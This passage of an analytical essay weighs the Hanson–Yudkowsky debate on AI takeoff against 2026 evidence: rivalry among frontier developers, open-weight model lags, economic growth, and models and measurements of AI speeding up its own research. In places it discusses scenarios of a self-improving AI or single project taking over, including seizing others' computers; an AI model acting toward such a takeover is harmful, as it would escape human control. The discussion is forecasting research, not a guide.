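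Hanson's argument that past success makes further success easier is awkward for his own position. At Jane Street he argued that large cities and nations can grow larger because they start out large, and that a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few (pp. 446 and 457). He used this argument against the loner in a basement, who has no users. But it also favours the largest AI company over its smaller rivals, because that company has the most revenue and the most customers to learn from.

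So far this advantage has not kept anyone in first place. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI led at the end of 2024, Google took the lead in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI took it back in April. Google was narrowly ahead again in February 2026, then fell behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's early September model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157 and that its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, three points below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic took the lead in November. Google could not have recovered so quickly if early success were very hard to overcome.

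Chips are harder to share than ideas. Epoch AI's June newsletter reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. When capacity is scarce, a company that reserves chips years ahead leaves fewer for everyone else. This resembles Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI taking over other people's computers, though it is legal and much milder.

Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, and that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Legal barriers, another of Hanson's factors, therefore widen the gap between the two countries, though smuggling partly offsets this.

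### What keeps them close

Similar designs and copied methods narrow the gaps, and so do business ties. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds as well as its own service, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Amazon has a competing model, Ergo, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. When one developer does well, part of the money goes to its rivals, which is what Hanson meant when he wrote that "winner gains are also supplier gains".

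These ties would matter less to a developer whose AI could earn or build whatever it needed without partners. They could also allow a government that controlled the supply of advanced chips to favour one developer and cut off the others. For now, they give the leading companies reasons to keep supplying each other.

Customers also help the followers survive. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025, but that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March, although the comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is from a later date.

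Many of these customers do not need the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Developers of the best models also compete on price. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). A price war leaves the leader with less money to spend on extending its lead.

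The leading companies have different strengths too. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but thought it was bad at software engineering. Several companies can therefore each be the best choice for some customers, which is Hanson's point about niches.

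Hanson wrote that with more competitors, the best exceeds the second best by less but exceeds the average by more. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of three competitors is on average 0.85 standard deviations ahead of the second. The best of ten is only 0.54 ahead of the second, but 1.54 above the average. But if quality depends mostly on rare, very large insights, adding competitors can widen the leader's margin over the second, because each new entrant is another chance for someone to find an enormous one. The disagreement over lumpiness therefore also affects whether more competition keeps the leaders close.

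### The size of the lead

Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. The previous best was 169. According to Epoch AI, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead can be converted into time:

lead in months = 12 × lead in points ÷ points gained per year = 12 × 5 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3

On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models topped the index with roughly equal scores. Anthropic's four-month lead had lasted about a week. OpenAI could not have built a rival that quickly, so it must have been developing one for months. The four-month figure therefore measures how large Anthropic's jump was compared with ordinary progress, not how long a competitor needed to match it.

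The conversion also assumes steady progress. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, which Epoch AI measured as a lag of four months. The conversion would have given nearly seven months. The frontier was apparently rising faster than its longer trend. If so, five points represent less than four months.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that scored 158, ran from 155 to 166. Epoch AI also recalculates the index as results come in, and GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 in Lee's article to 169 in the newsletter of 23 October. Some of these errors probably affect all models alike, so the differences between models may be more reliable than the scores. But a lead of two or three points is still weak evidence that one model is better than another.

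There are several estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its lag was 93 days that day, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows every day until the next release, so it depends partly on the date of measurement.

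Researchers have also measured the lag in narrower fields. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity, in work that Mantell and Stewart summarise. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and separated tests with public questions from those with private ones.

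| Models that trail | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | Broad index (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | Broad index (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Broad index (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Best open-weight model, October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart) | 6 to 7 months |
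| Best open-weight models, August 2026 | Cybersecurity (Semafor) | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Public tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models | Private tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 | Broad index (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Nearly every lag in the table is shorter than the lead of about a year that Hanson allowed the top brain-emulation project, even though language model developers had more freedom to go in different directions than emulation projects would have. The leading American companies are much closer to each other.

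The lags show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, and Caixin Global put the remaining gap at 2.7 per cent. Both findings can be true, because when the best models improve quickly, a small difference in scores is enough to leave a developer several months behind. A company can also stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability changes.

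### What public scores miss

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that the research group PSI had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. OpenAI also used an internal model to disprove the Erdős conjecture in May. Developers therefore have stronger systems than those they sell, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the published scores earlier in private.

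Secrecy does not necessarily make the real lead longer, because followers have unreleased models too:

real lead = public lead + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches one an American company released three months earlier. If the American company had kept its model private for four months before release and the Chinese company had kept its own private for one, the real lead was six months. If both waited equally long, the lead was three months. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well enough to correct for them.

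Some models are available only to selected customers, at least at first. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public but keeps Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted groups (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September, two weeks before the public. OpenAI began with selected organisations and promised its paying customers access within days. Delays this short hardly affect the measured lags. Lasting restrictions matter more, because they can give a developer and its chosen partners abilities in hacking or biology that nobody else can buy.

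Broad scores can also hide a large gap in one important skill. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 was comparable with the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), and at release it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index. The British and American governments then tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In one of the tests, ExploitBench, a model receives a known software flaw and has to develop a complete attack from it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in the assessment, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

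The larger lag on private tests also suggests that public scores may make followers look closer than they are, since developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions. Hong and Greg Burnham also gave models 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled fairly well.

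A test that is too easy also hides the leader's advantage. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. A rival with 95 per cent would look almost equal, even if Astra could solve much harder problems that the test doesn't contain. Still, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, so the best public model, whatever its lead, can't yet replace a small research institute.

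No single project has dominated so far, which favours Hanson. First place has changed hands repeatedly, and even a large correction for secrecy would leave several companies within a year of each other. But Yudkowsky expected ordinary competition before the critical point, so this result is only slightly less likely on his view. If its probability was 0.95 on Hanson's view and 0.8 on Yudkowsky's, the odds in Hanson's favour rise by a factor of about 1.2. Part of this small gain comes from copying between developers, for which Hanson has already received credit. The evidence also covers only the period before AI does most of the work of improving AI, after which a small lead might suddenly widen.

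### Three companies at the front

An industry without a single winner may still have very few competitors. The five best models in Mantell and Stewart's October ranking came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI found that only American models had led its index since 2023. Cloutier and colleagues described the market for AI as an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" that open-weight models had only recently begun to disrupt.

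A second group is not far behind. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in April 2026, when the best public models scored about 158. China has several serious developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. Caixin Global reports that the AI Index counted 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. This broader count suggests many competitors, nearly all of them American or Chinese.

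Many groups can afford to train a model that is half a year behind the best, though hardly any can afford to lead. Training Kimi K2.5 would have taken about four million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, assuming 4×10^14 useful operations a second. At $3 an hour, that comes to about $12 million, while the most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions. The $12 million leaves out salaries, experiments, failed runs and the cost of serving customers.

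In Hanson's 2008 scenario for emulations, dozens of groups could enter and one firm or nation could still end up far richer than the rest. A few giant companies in the United States fit that scenario fairly well, but they fit less well with his general picture of innovation, in which a large community of builders and users improves a technology together. The users are all over the world, but a few companies build the best systems, and they publish less and less about their methods.

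Participation is broad in some respects. Thousands of businesses build products on language models, and open-weight developers give away systems only months behind the best. But a merger, a bankruptcy or a government decision could plausibly reduce the three leading companies to two or one, even if no AI suddenly improved itself. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would be so widely used while so few companies led its development.

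### The team in the basement

Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to come from a much smaller group. At Jane Street in 2011 he adopted someone else's phrase for his scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement" (p. 436). He pictured a programming team much like the small AI projects of the time. It would combine some new deep insights of its own with published ones and, after a while in the basement, produce an AI able to reprogram itself. He expected this AI to be a prototype that might use some published software but would not come from an industry of companies trading parts (p. 458).

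Hanson compared this team to a James Bond villain, or to Jules Verne's Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine technology with a few followers (pp. 438–439). He said this made good fiction, but that real isolated groups did not out-invent everyone else. In his car industry example, an inventor can build one car without worrying about roads or repair shops, but once there is an industry, each firm's products have to fit with those of thousands of others.

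The AI industry of 2026 looks like Hanson's scenario. Its leading developers need chip makers, power companies, cloud providers and many paying customers. Small groups have mattered mainly as starting points. Eight people wrote Google's transformer paper. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and overtook far larger companies within a few years. These cases support Yudkowsky's view that a few talented people can change the field. But other companies could build on the transformer only because Google published it, and Anthropic had to become a very large customer of its own competitors.

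This verdict favours Hanson but adds almost nothing to his score. Once it was clear that the best AI needed enormous compute, large organisations were already very likely to build it. If that likelihood was 0.98 on Hanson's view and 0.9 on Yudkowsky's, his score rises by a factor of only about 1.1. Yudkowsky's defenders can also argue that the decisive system does not exist yet, and that a small team might still build it with a far more efficient design. Even if a company worth trillions of dollars builds it instead, Yudkowsky could still be right that one project takes over, though not that a small team in a basement would do it.

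### Sales to the world and economic growth

Hanson pictured the new machines spreading through the world economy rather than staying with one project in a basement. He told the Jane Street audience it was "quite likely" that economic growth could become much faster, with everyone sharing, exchanging and using the machines (pp. 451–452). That exchange has begun. According to Cloutier and colleagues, by August 2026 Anthropic was earning money at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by selling access to its models. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, so customers keep a large part of the benefit.

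Selling AI to the world has not made the world economy grow much faster. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026. With a yearly growth rate g, the economy doubles in this many years:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at 3.1 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. Statisticians will not have full figures for 2026 until 2027, but no likely revision would change the comparison with Hanson's forecast. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year. Even his slowest multiplier, which implies doubling about every three months, would make it 16 times as large.

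The AI industry is still too small to have such an effect directly. Anthropic's $65 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. The AI Index put investment in AI at $581.7 billion, according to Caixin Global, which is about 0.5 per cent. Building data centres temporarily adds to measured output, even if the AI in them never makes anyone more productive.

The larger effect should come from customers who get more done. Caixin Global also cites productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent. A rough rule for the effect on the whole economy is:

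gain in total output ≈ share of the economy affected × gain in productivity there

If AI raises productivity by 30 per cent in work that makes up 5 per cent of the economy, total output rises by 1.5 per cent. Spread over five years, that adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is valuable but hard to distinguish from normal variation. Growth would speed up dramatically only if AI could do a much larger share of the work, including the physical work and research that now limit everything else.

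At Jane Street, Hanson gave a similar explanation for why earlier computers had not overwhelmingly changed the growth rate. He said they were useful in some areas, but innovation depended mostly on having good ideas and trying them out in the right places (p. 453). Yudkowsky answered that computers had been running spreadsheets, not the algorithm in a human head. Language models now do much of what people use their heads for, so Yudkowsky's answer explains less than it did in 2011. The economy's slow response so far fits Hanson's explanation better.

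Economic growth has so far been ordinary, which is what Hanson expected before a new growth mode and Yudkowsky expected before a foom. Hanson wrote that earlier growth modes had appeared "with little warning" and that the next transition would take a few years at most (p. 22). Because ordinary growth is nearly as probable on one view as on the other, it barely changes the odds between them, and the verdict on growth is undecided. Ordinary growth does not fit the idea that wide sales of AI already amount to a distributed takeoff, but Hanson never made that claim. The evidence would favour Hanson if growth rose sharply in many countries while several developers stayed close together, and Yudkowsky if one developer pulled away before the rest of the economy had changed much.

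## AI that speeds up its own improvement

AI developers have stayed close in capability while people have directed most of the research. Yudkowsky expected the decisive change to come when an AI took over its own improvement, because each improvement would then help it find the next. Hanson also expected machines to help build better machines, but he doubted that this feedback loop would behave very differently from earlier ones. The speed of AI takeoff depends largely on how strong this loop is, which researchers have recently begun to measure.

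### Stall or explode

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better program for storing and retrieving memories. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses such a program itself (page 240 of the Hanson and Yudkowsky ebook). If it writes and installs a better one, it will do all its later work a little better, including its next attempt to improve its memory.

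He compared this with two ways of owning a bond (pp. 244–246). An owner who spends the interest receives $10 every year, so the total rises in a straight line. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets compound growth. In the first case the total, y, depends only on the time, t:

y = F(t)

Feeding the output back in makes the speed of growth depend on the total reached so far:

dy/dt = F(y)

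If F(y) is proportional to y, each doubling takes the same time. If F(y) rises less than proportionally, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises more than proportionally, each takes less time.

Yudkowsky held that evolution had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, and that human brains had then made knowledge grow exponentially or faster. If an AI began to improve itself, he expected progress to "either flatline or blow up" (p. 249). For example, a program that speeds up other programs might speed itself up once by 50 per cent and then never improve again. Steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow coincidence that he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He did not believe that anyone could predict an AI's actual path by solving equations (p. 246), so he made only a qualitative claim.

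Hanson replied that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new ways to grow, and that the question was how similar those cases were to this one (p. 251). He also objected that many growth loops do not accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's equation left out factors found in standard models of economic growth, including the number of workers, the amount of equipment and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

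Hanson also compares minds with cities in a satirical 2010 post (pp. 231–233), in which a brilliantly planned city attracts more people with every improvement, until its planners can pay for an army and enslave everyone. Nobody fears such a loop in a real city. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers better evidence for his point. It cites studies of industries from farming to semiconductors, all of which have needed more and more research effort to keep growth steady, even though better technology also helps researchers.

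These examples show that a feedback loop does not guarantee an explosion, which Yudkowsky accepted. He answered that the old loops all ran through human brains that nobody could redesign. He also noted that evolution had met no visible diminishing returns on the way from apes to people (p. 244). But that is a single case of blind search, so it is weak evidence about researchers who try the easiest ideas first.

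### Shulman's model of the loop

Carl Shulman, the guest who had argued with Hanson about brain emulations, described the loop with three quantities (pp. 108–109). The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the emulations. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has h × e researchers at work, and its knowledge grows at this rate:

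ds/dt = h × e(s)

The same calculation works for language models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens on average. If models were as good as expert researchers and needed no more computing power than they do now, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten.

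Shulman did not say how efficiency depends on accumulated research. The simplest choice is a power law, where c is a constant:

e = c × s^r

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when accumulated research, s, doubles. Each doubling of s requires twice as much research as the last, but the project has 2^r times as many researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

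| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First 3 doublings | First 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 101 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2.6 years | 7.2 years |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years. Something would run out before then, but only after the project had increased its accumulated research a millionfold.

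The last column supports Yudkowsky's keyhole argument, since a small difference in r separates seven years from a century. The argument is less useful over short periods, because the first three doublings take about three years in every case. A loop that will eventually explode can therefore look like steady growth for a long time, and so can one that will eventually stall.

Shulman also claimed that if a project had the right amount of hardware for steady doubling, ten times as much hardware would cause "an immediate explosion of improvement in software" (p. 109). This is wrong in the power-law version. Ten times the hardware makes each doubling take a tenth of the time but does not change r, so at r = 0.8 progress still keeps slowing down. At r = 1, any amount of hardware gives steady doubling, and adding more only makes the doubling faster.

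The burst of progress could still be enormous, and to people outside the project it might look very much like an explosion. At r = 0.8, a project with ten times the hardware would complete nearly 17 doublings in six years, compared with fewer than five on the original hardware. Its pace would then have slowed back to one doubling a year.

More hardware could turn a stall into growth if the project also lost knowledge. Yudkowsky's comparison with a pile of uranium works because some neutrons escape, and a larger pile loses a smaller share of them. If research similarly went out of date at a yearly rate d, the equation would become:

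ds/dt = h × e(s) − d × s

At r = 1, the project would then stall if h × c were below d and grow if it were above. Hardware could also matter if r rose as research accumulated, because more hardware would bring the project to a higher r sooner. Shulman's remark depends on some assumption of this kind, which he did not state.

The philosopher Toby Ord found another weakness in the choice between stalling and exploding. In a power-law model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a counterexample in which A is an AI's capability:

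dA/dt = A × log(A)

Doubling A more than doubles its speed of growth, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but it always stays finite. Some outcomes therefore lie between steady growth and a mathematical explosion. The difference hardly matters for safety, since such growth would still soon be extremely fast.

Ord also argues that an AI has to design a successor, and someone has to train that successor and put it to work, before it can design the next one. If each round takes a fixed time, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more. If every round took three months and doubled capability, capability would grow 16-fold in a year. A foom within hours would require an AI that could make itself much smarter without a long new training run, perhaps by repeatedly adding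 to its existing training.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

In a 2013 report Yudkowsky called the central quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts. Economists make this measurable by comparing two growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, uses an earlier estimate of about 1.25 for software such as computer vision and chess programs. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, published by Epoch AI in 2025, which found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, with the lowest starting at 0.38 and the highest ending at 3.21, and only one of the three lies entirely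 above 1.

Chan and colleagues worked out what the average of these central values would mean if AI did all the research. They started with the recent rate of progress, at which better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is now.

That date depends on more than r. In their model, better software and more researchers affect progress like this:

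dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A higher λ means that extra researchers add more, a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and r is λ ÷ β. Chan and colleagues used 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. In the standard economic model of innovation, as Ord describes it, λ cannot exceed 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Halving both λ and β leaves r the same, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

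The estimates of r may be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published researchers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields. Compute was also growing quickly in the years they studied, so some of the progress they credited to research may have needed larger computers. On the other hand, most such estimates leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, which have recently been important.

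A deeper problem with the power-law model is that it treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The power-law model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Twenty million copies of an AI model that cannot choose a good experiment may also fail to match a researcher like him.

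Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread over more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both:

binding returns = the smaller of (efficiency returns, capability returns)

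He estimates efficiency returns at 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that drew values from these ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest progress produced one.

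The next table puts the central estimates into Shulman's model, assuming that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

| Estimate | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.95 times |
| *GATE* | 1.25 | 0.84 times |
| Ho and Whitfill, lowest of three areas | 1.2 | 0.87 times |
| Ho and Whitfill, highest of three areas | 1.9 | 0.54 times |

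All four estimates are above 1, which slightly favours Yudkowsky, since the figure for other industries is usually well below 1. But the uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than its distance from 1, and the estimates share some data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reviewed the earlier work and called it inconclusive, and the evidence is still inconclusive.

The total amount of AI research could also grow very fast without r exceeding 1, because companies keep buying chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold, the combined research labour of people and AI would still grow far faster than it used to. This growth depends on factories, power stations and investors, so it is closer to Hanson's economy-wide takeoff than to a mind rewriting itself.

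### Whether compute holds back research

An AI that thinks of a better training method still has to test it, and tests use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research compute for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. If experiments limit progress, millions of AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

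In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is high, a laboratory short of chips can compensate by putting more thought into each experiment. When it is close to zero, research needs chips and thought in nearly fixed proportions, so extra thought is of little use without more chips.

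In Whitfill and Wu's first model, thinking and compute were good substitutes, so a shortage of compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Their second model included the growing size of the experiments needed to learn about the largest AI models. In that model, the elasticity of substitution was about zero, so more thinking brought little without more compute. Whitfill and Wu had too little data on compute and wages to settle which model was right. The answer depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will happen in a very large AI model.

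Past evidence on this is mixed. Scaling laws let researchers predict a large model's error from small ones, but the transformer's biggest advantages appeared only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme formula to show what this could mean, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more compute. Many AI researchers working together could invent the best possible design and still have to wait years for the computers to run it. But if compute stopped growing and they had a reason to look, they might find designs that suit smaller computers.

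Progress can also run out in one part of the work and not in another. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, an AI can at most double the program's speed. AI may be very good at this sort of improvement, because a computer can check the result immediately, but much worse at inventing new designs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the likely result as a growth spurt that stalls once the remaining slow part limits overall progress. This resembles Yudkowsky's self-improving program that gets one boost and stops, except that people can then work on the slow part and start another spurt.

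Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, thinks recent experience rules out the strongest version of the compute bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that AI labour has already helped to make progress about twice as fast without compute limiting it. He still finds it plausible that compute will hold back research later, and has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. His caution is reasonable, because a tenfold speed-up would be much more demanding than a twofold one.

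### What would researchers lose without AI?

In "Sustained Strong Recursion" (pp. 318–327), Yudkowsky proposed testing how strong a feedback loop is by asking how much progress would slow if the researchers lost the tool. If a chip designer's work would slow only slightly without the latest computers, better computers do not yet contribute much to producing better computers.

Nobody has taken AI away from a whole laboratory for a year to measure how much it speeds up research. In the closest experiment, a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. That result is a good reason to be cautious about impressive demonstrations, but the trial measured programming with tools from early 2025, not research with the much stronger agents of 2026.

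Surveys give much higher figures. Technical workers told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive in early 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are people's estimates of their own productivity. METR (2026) thought one such survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people have trouble judging these effects accurately.

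By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. In a discussion of that figure started by Kwa, a researcher at METR, one reader considered a case in which people spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the number of finished projects. An eightfold rise in code must therefore include a good deal of code that people would not have bothered to write before, or reflect a shift towards projects that need more code.

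Anthropic has also estimated how much of the research AI does. The share of its research and development that Claude led under human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This measures who does the work, as rated by Anthropic's own models, and not how fast the field moves. If AI does a share a of the work in no time at all, and people spread themselves over the rest, the most this can speed things up is:

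speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

If AI does 26 per cent of the work, the whole goes 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the full effect could be larger. For a tenfold speed-up by automation alone, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work, because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. They measured progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice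 as Fast* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its rough guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. With that guess, it is possible to apply Yudkowsky's test:

loss without AI = 0.8 × (pace − 1) ÷ pace

Pace here means the current speed of progress divided by the earlier speed. METR estimated a pace of 1.9, but got 1.4 when it included models from other developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 when it used different methods of analysis.

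| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Slowdown if researchers lost the AI's contribution |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% |
| 1.4 | 23% |
| 1.9 | 38% |
| 2.9 | 52% |

Losing AI would therefore hurt Anthropic badly but would not stop its research. AI's contribution to its own improvement has become important, but people still account for most of the progress. The actual loss might be larger at first, because engineers who have handed their coding over to AI would need time to readjust to doing it themselves.

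There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the index covers well-defined tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate. The case for a lasting acceleration rests on models that outsiders cannot test. Still, the result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

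Yudkowsky's test can be made more precise. The loop sustains itself only if each new model speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement at least as quickly as the last. The test therefore depends on how much slower research would be with the previous model, rather than without AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, going back to Opus 4.7 would have to make Anthropic's research about 13 per cent slower.

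The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and the calculation takes at face value the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported:

gain per point = 4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

A fourfold gain is probably too high, and a twofold gain lowers the figure to about 4 per cent. On this measure, the loop was too weak to accelerate without more compute or people. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 may greatly understate the effect of the latest models.

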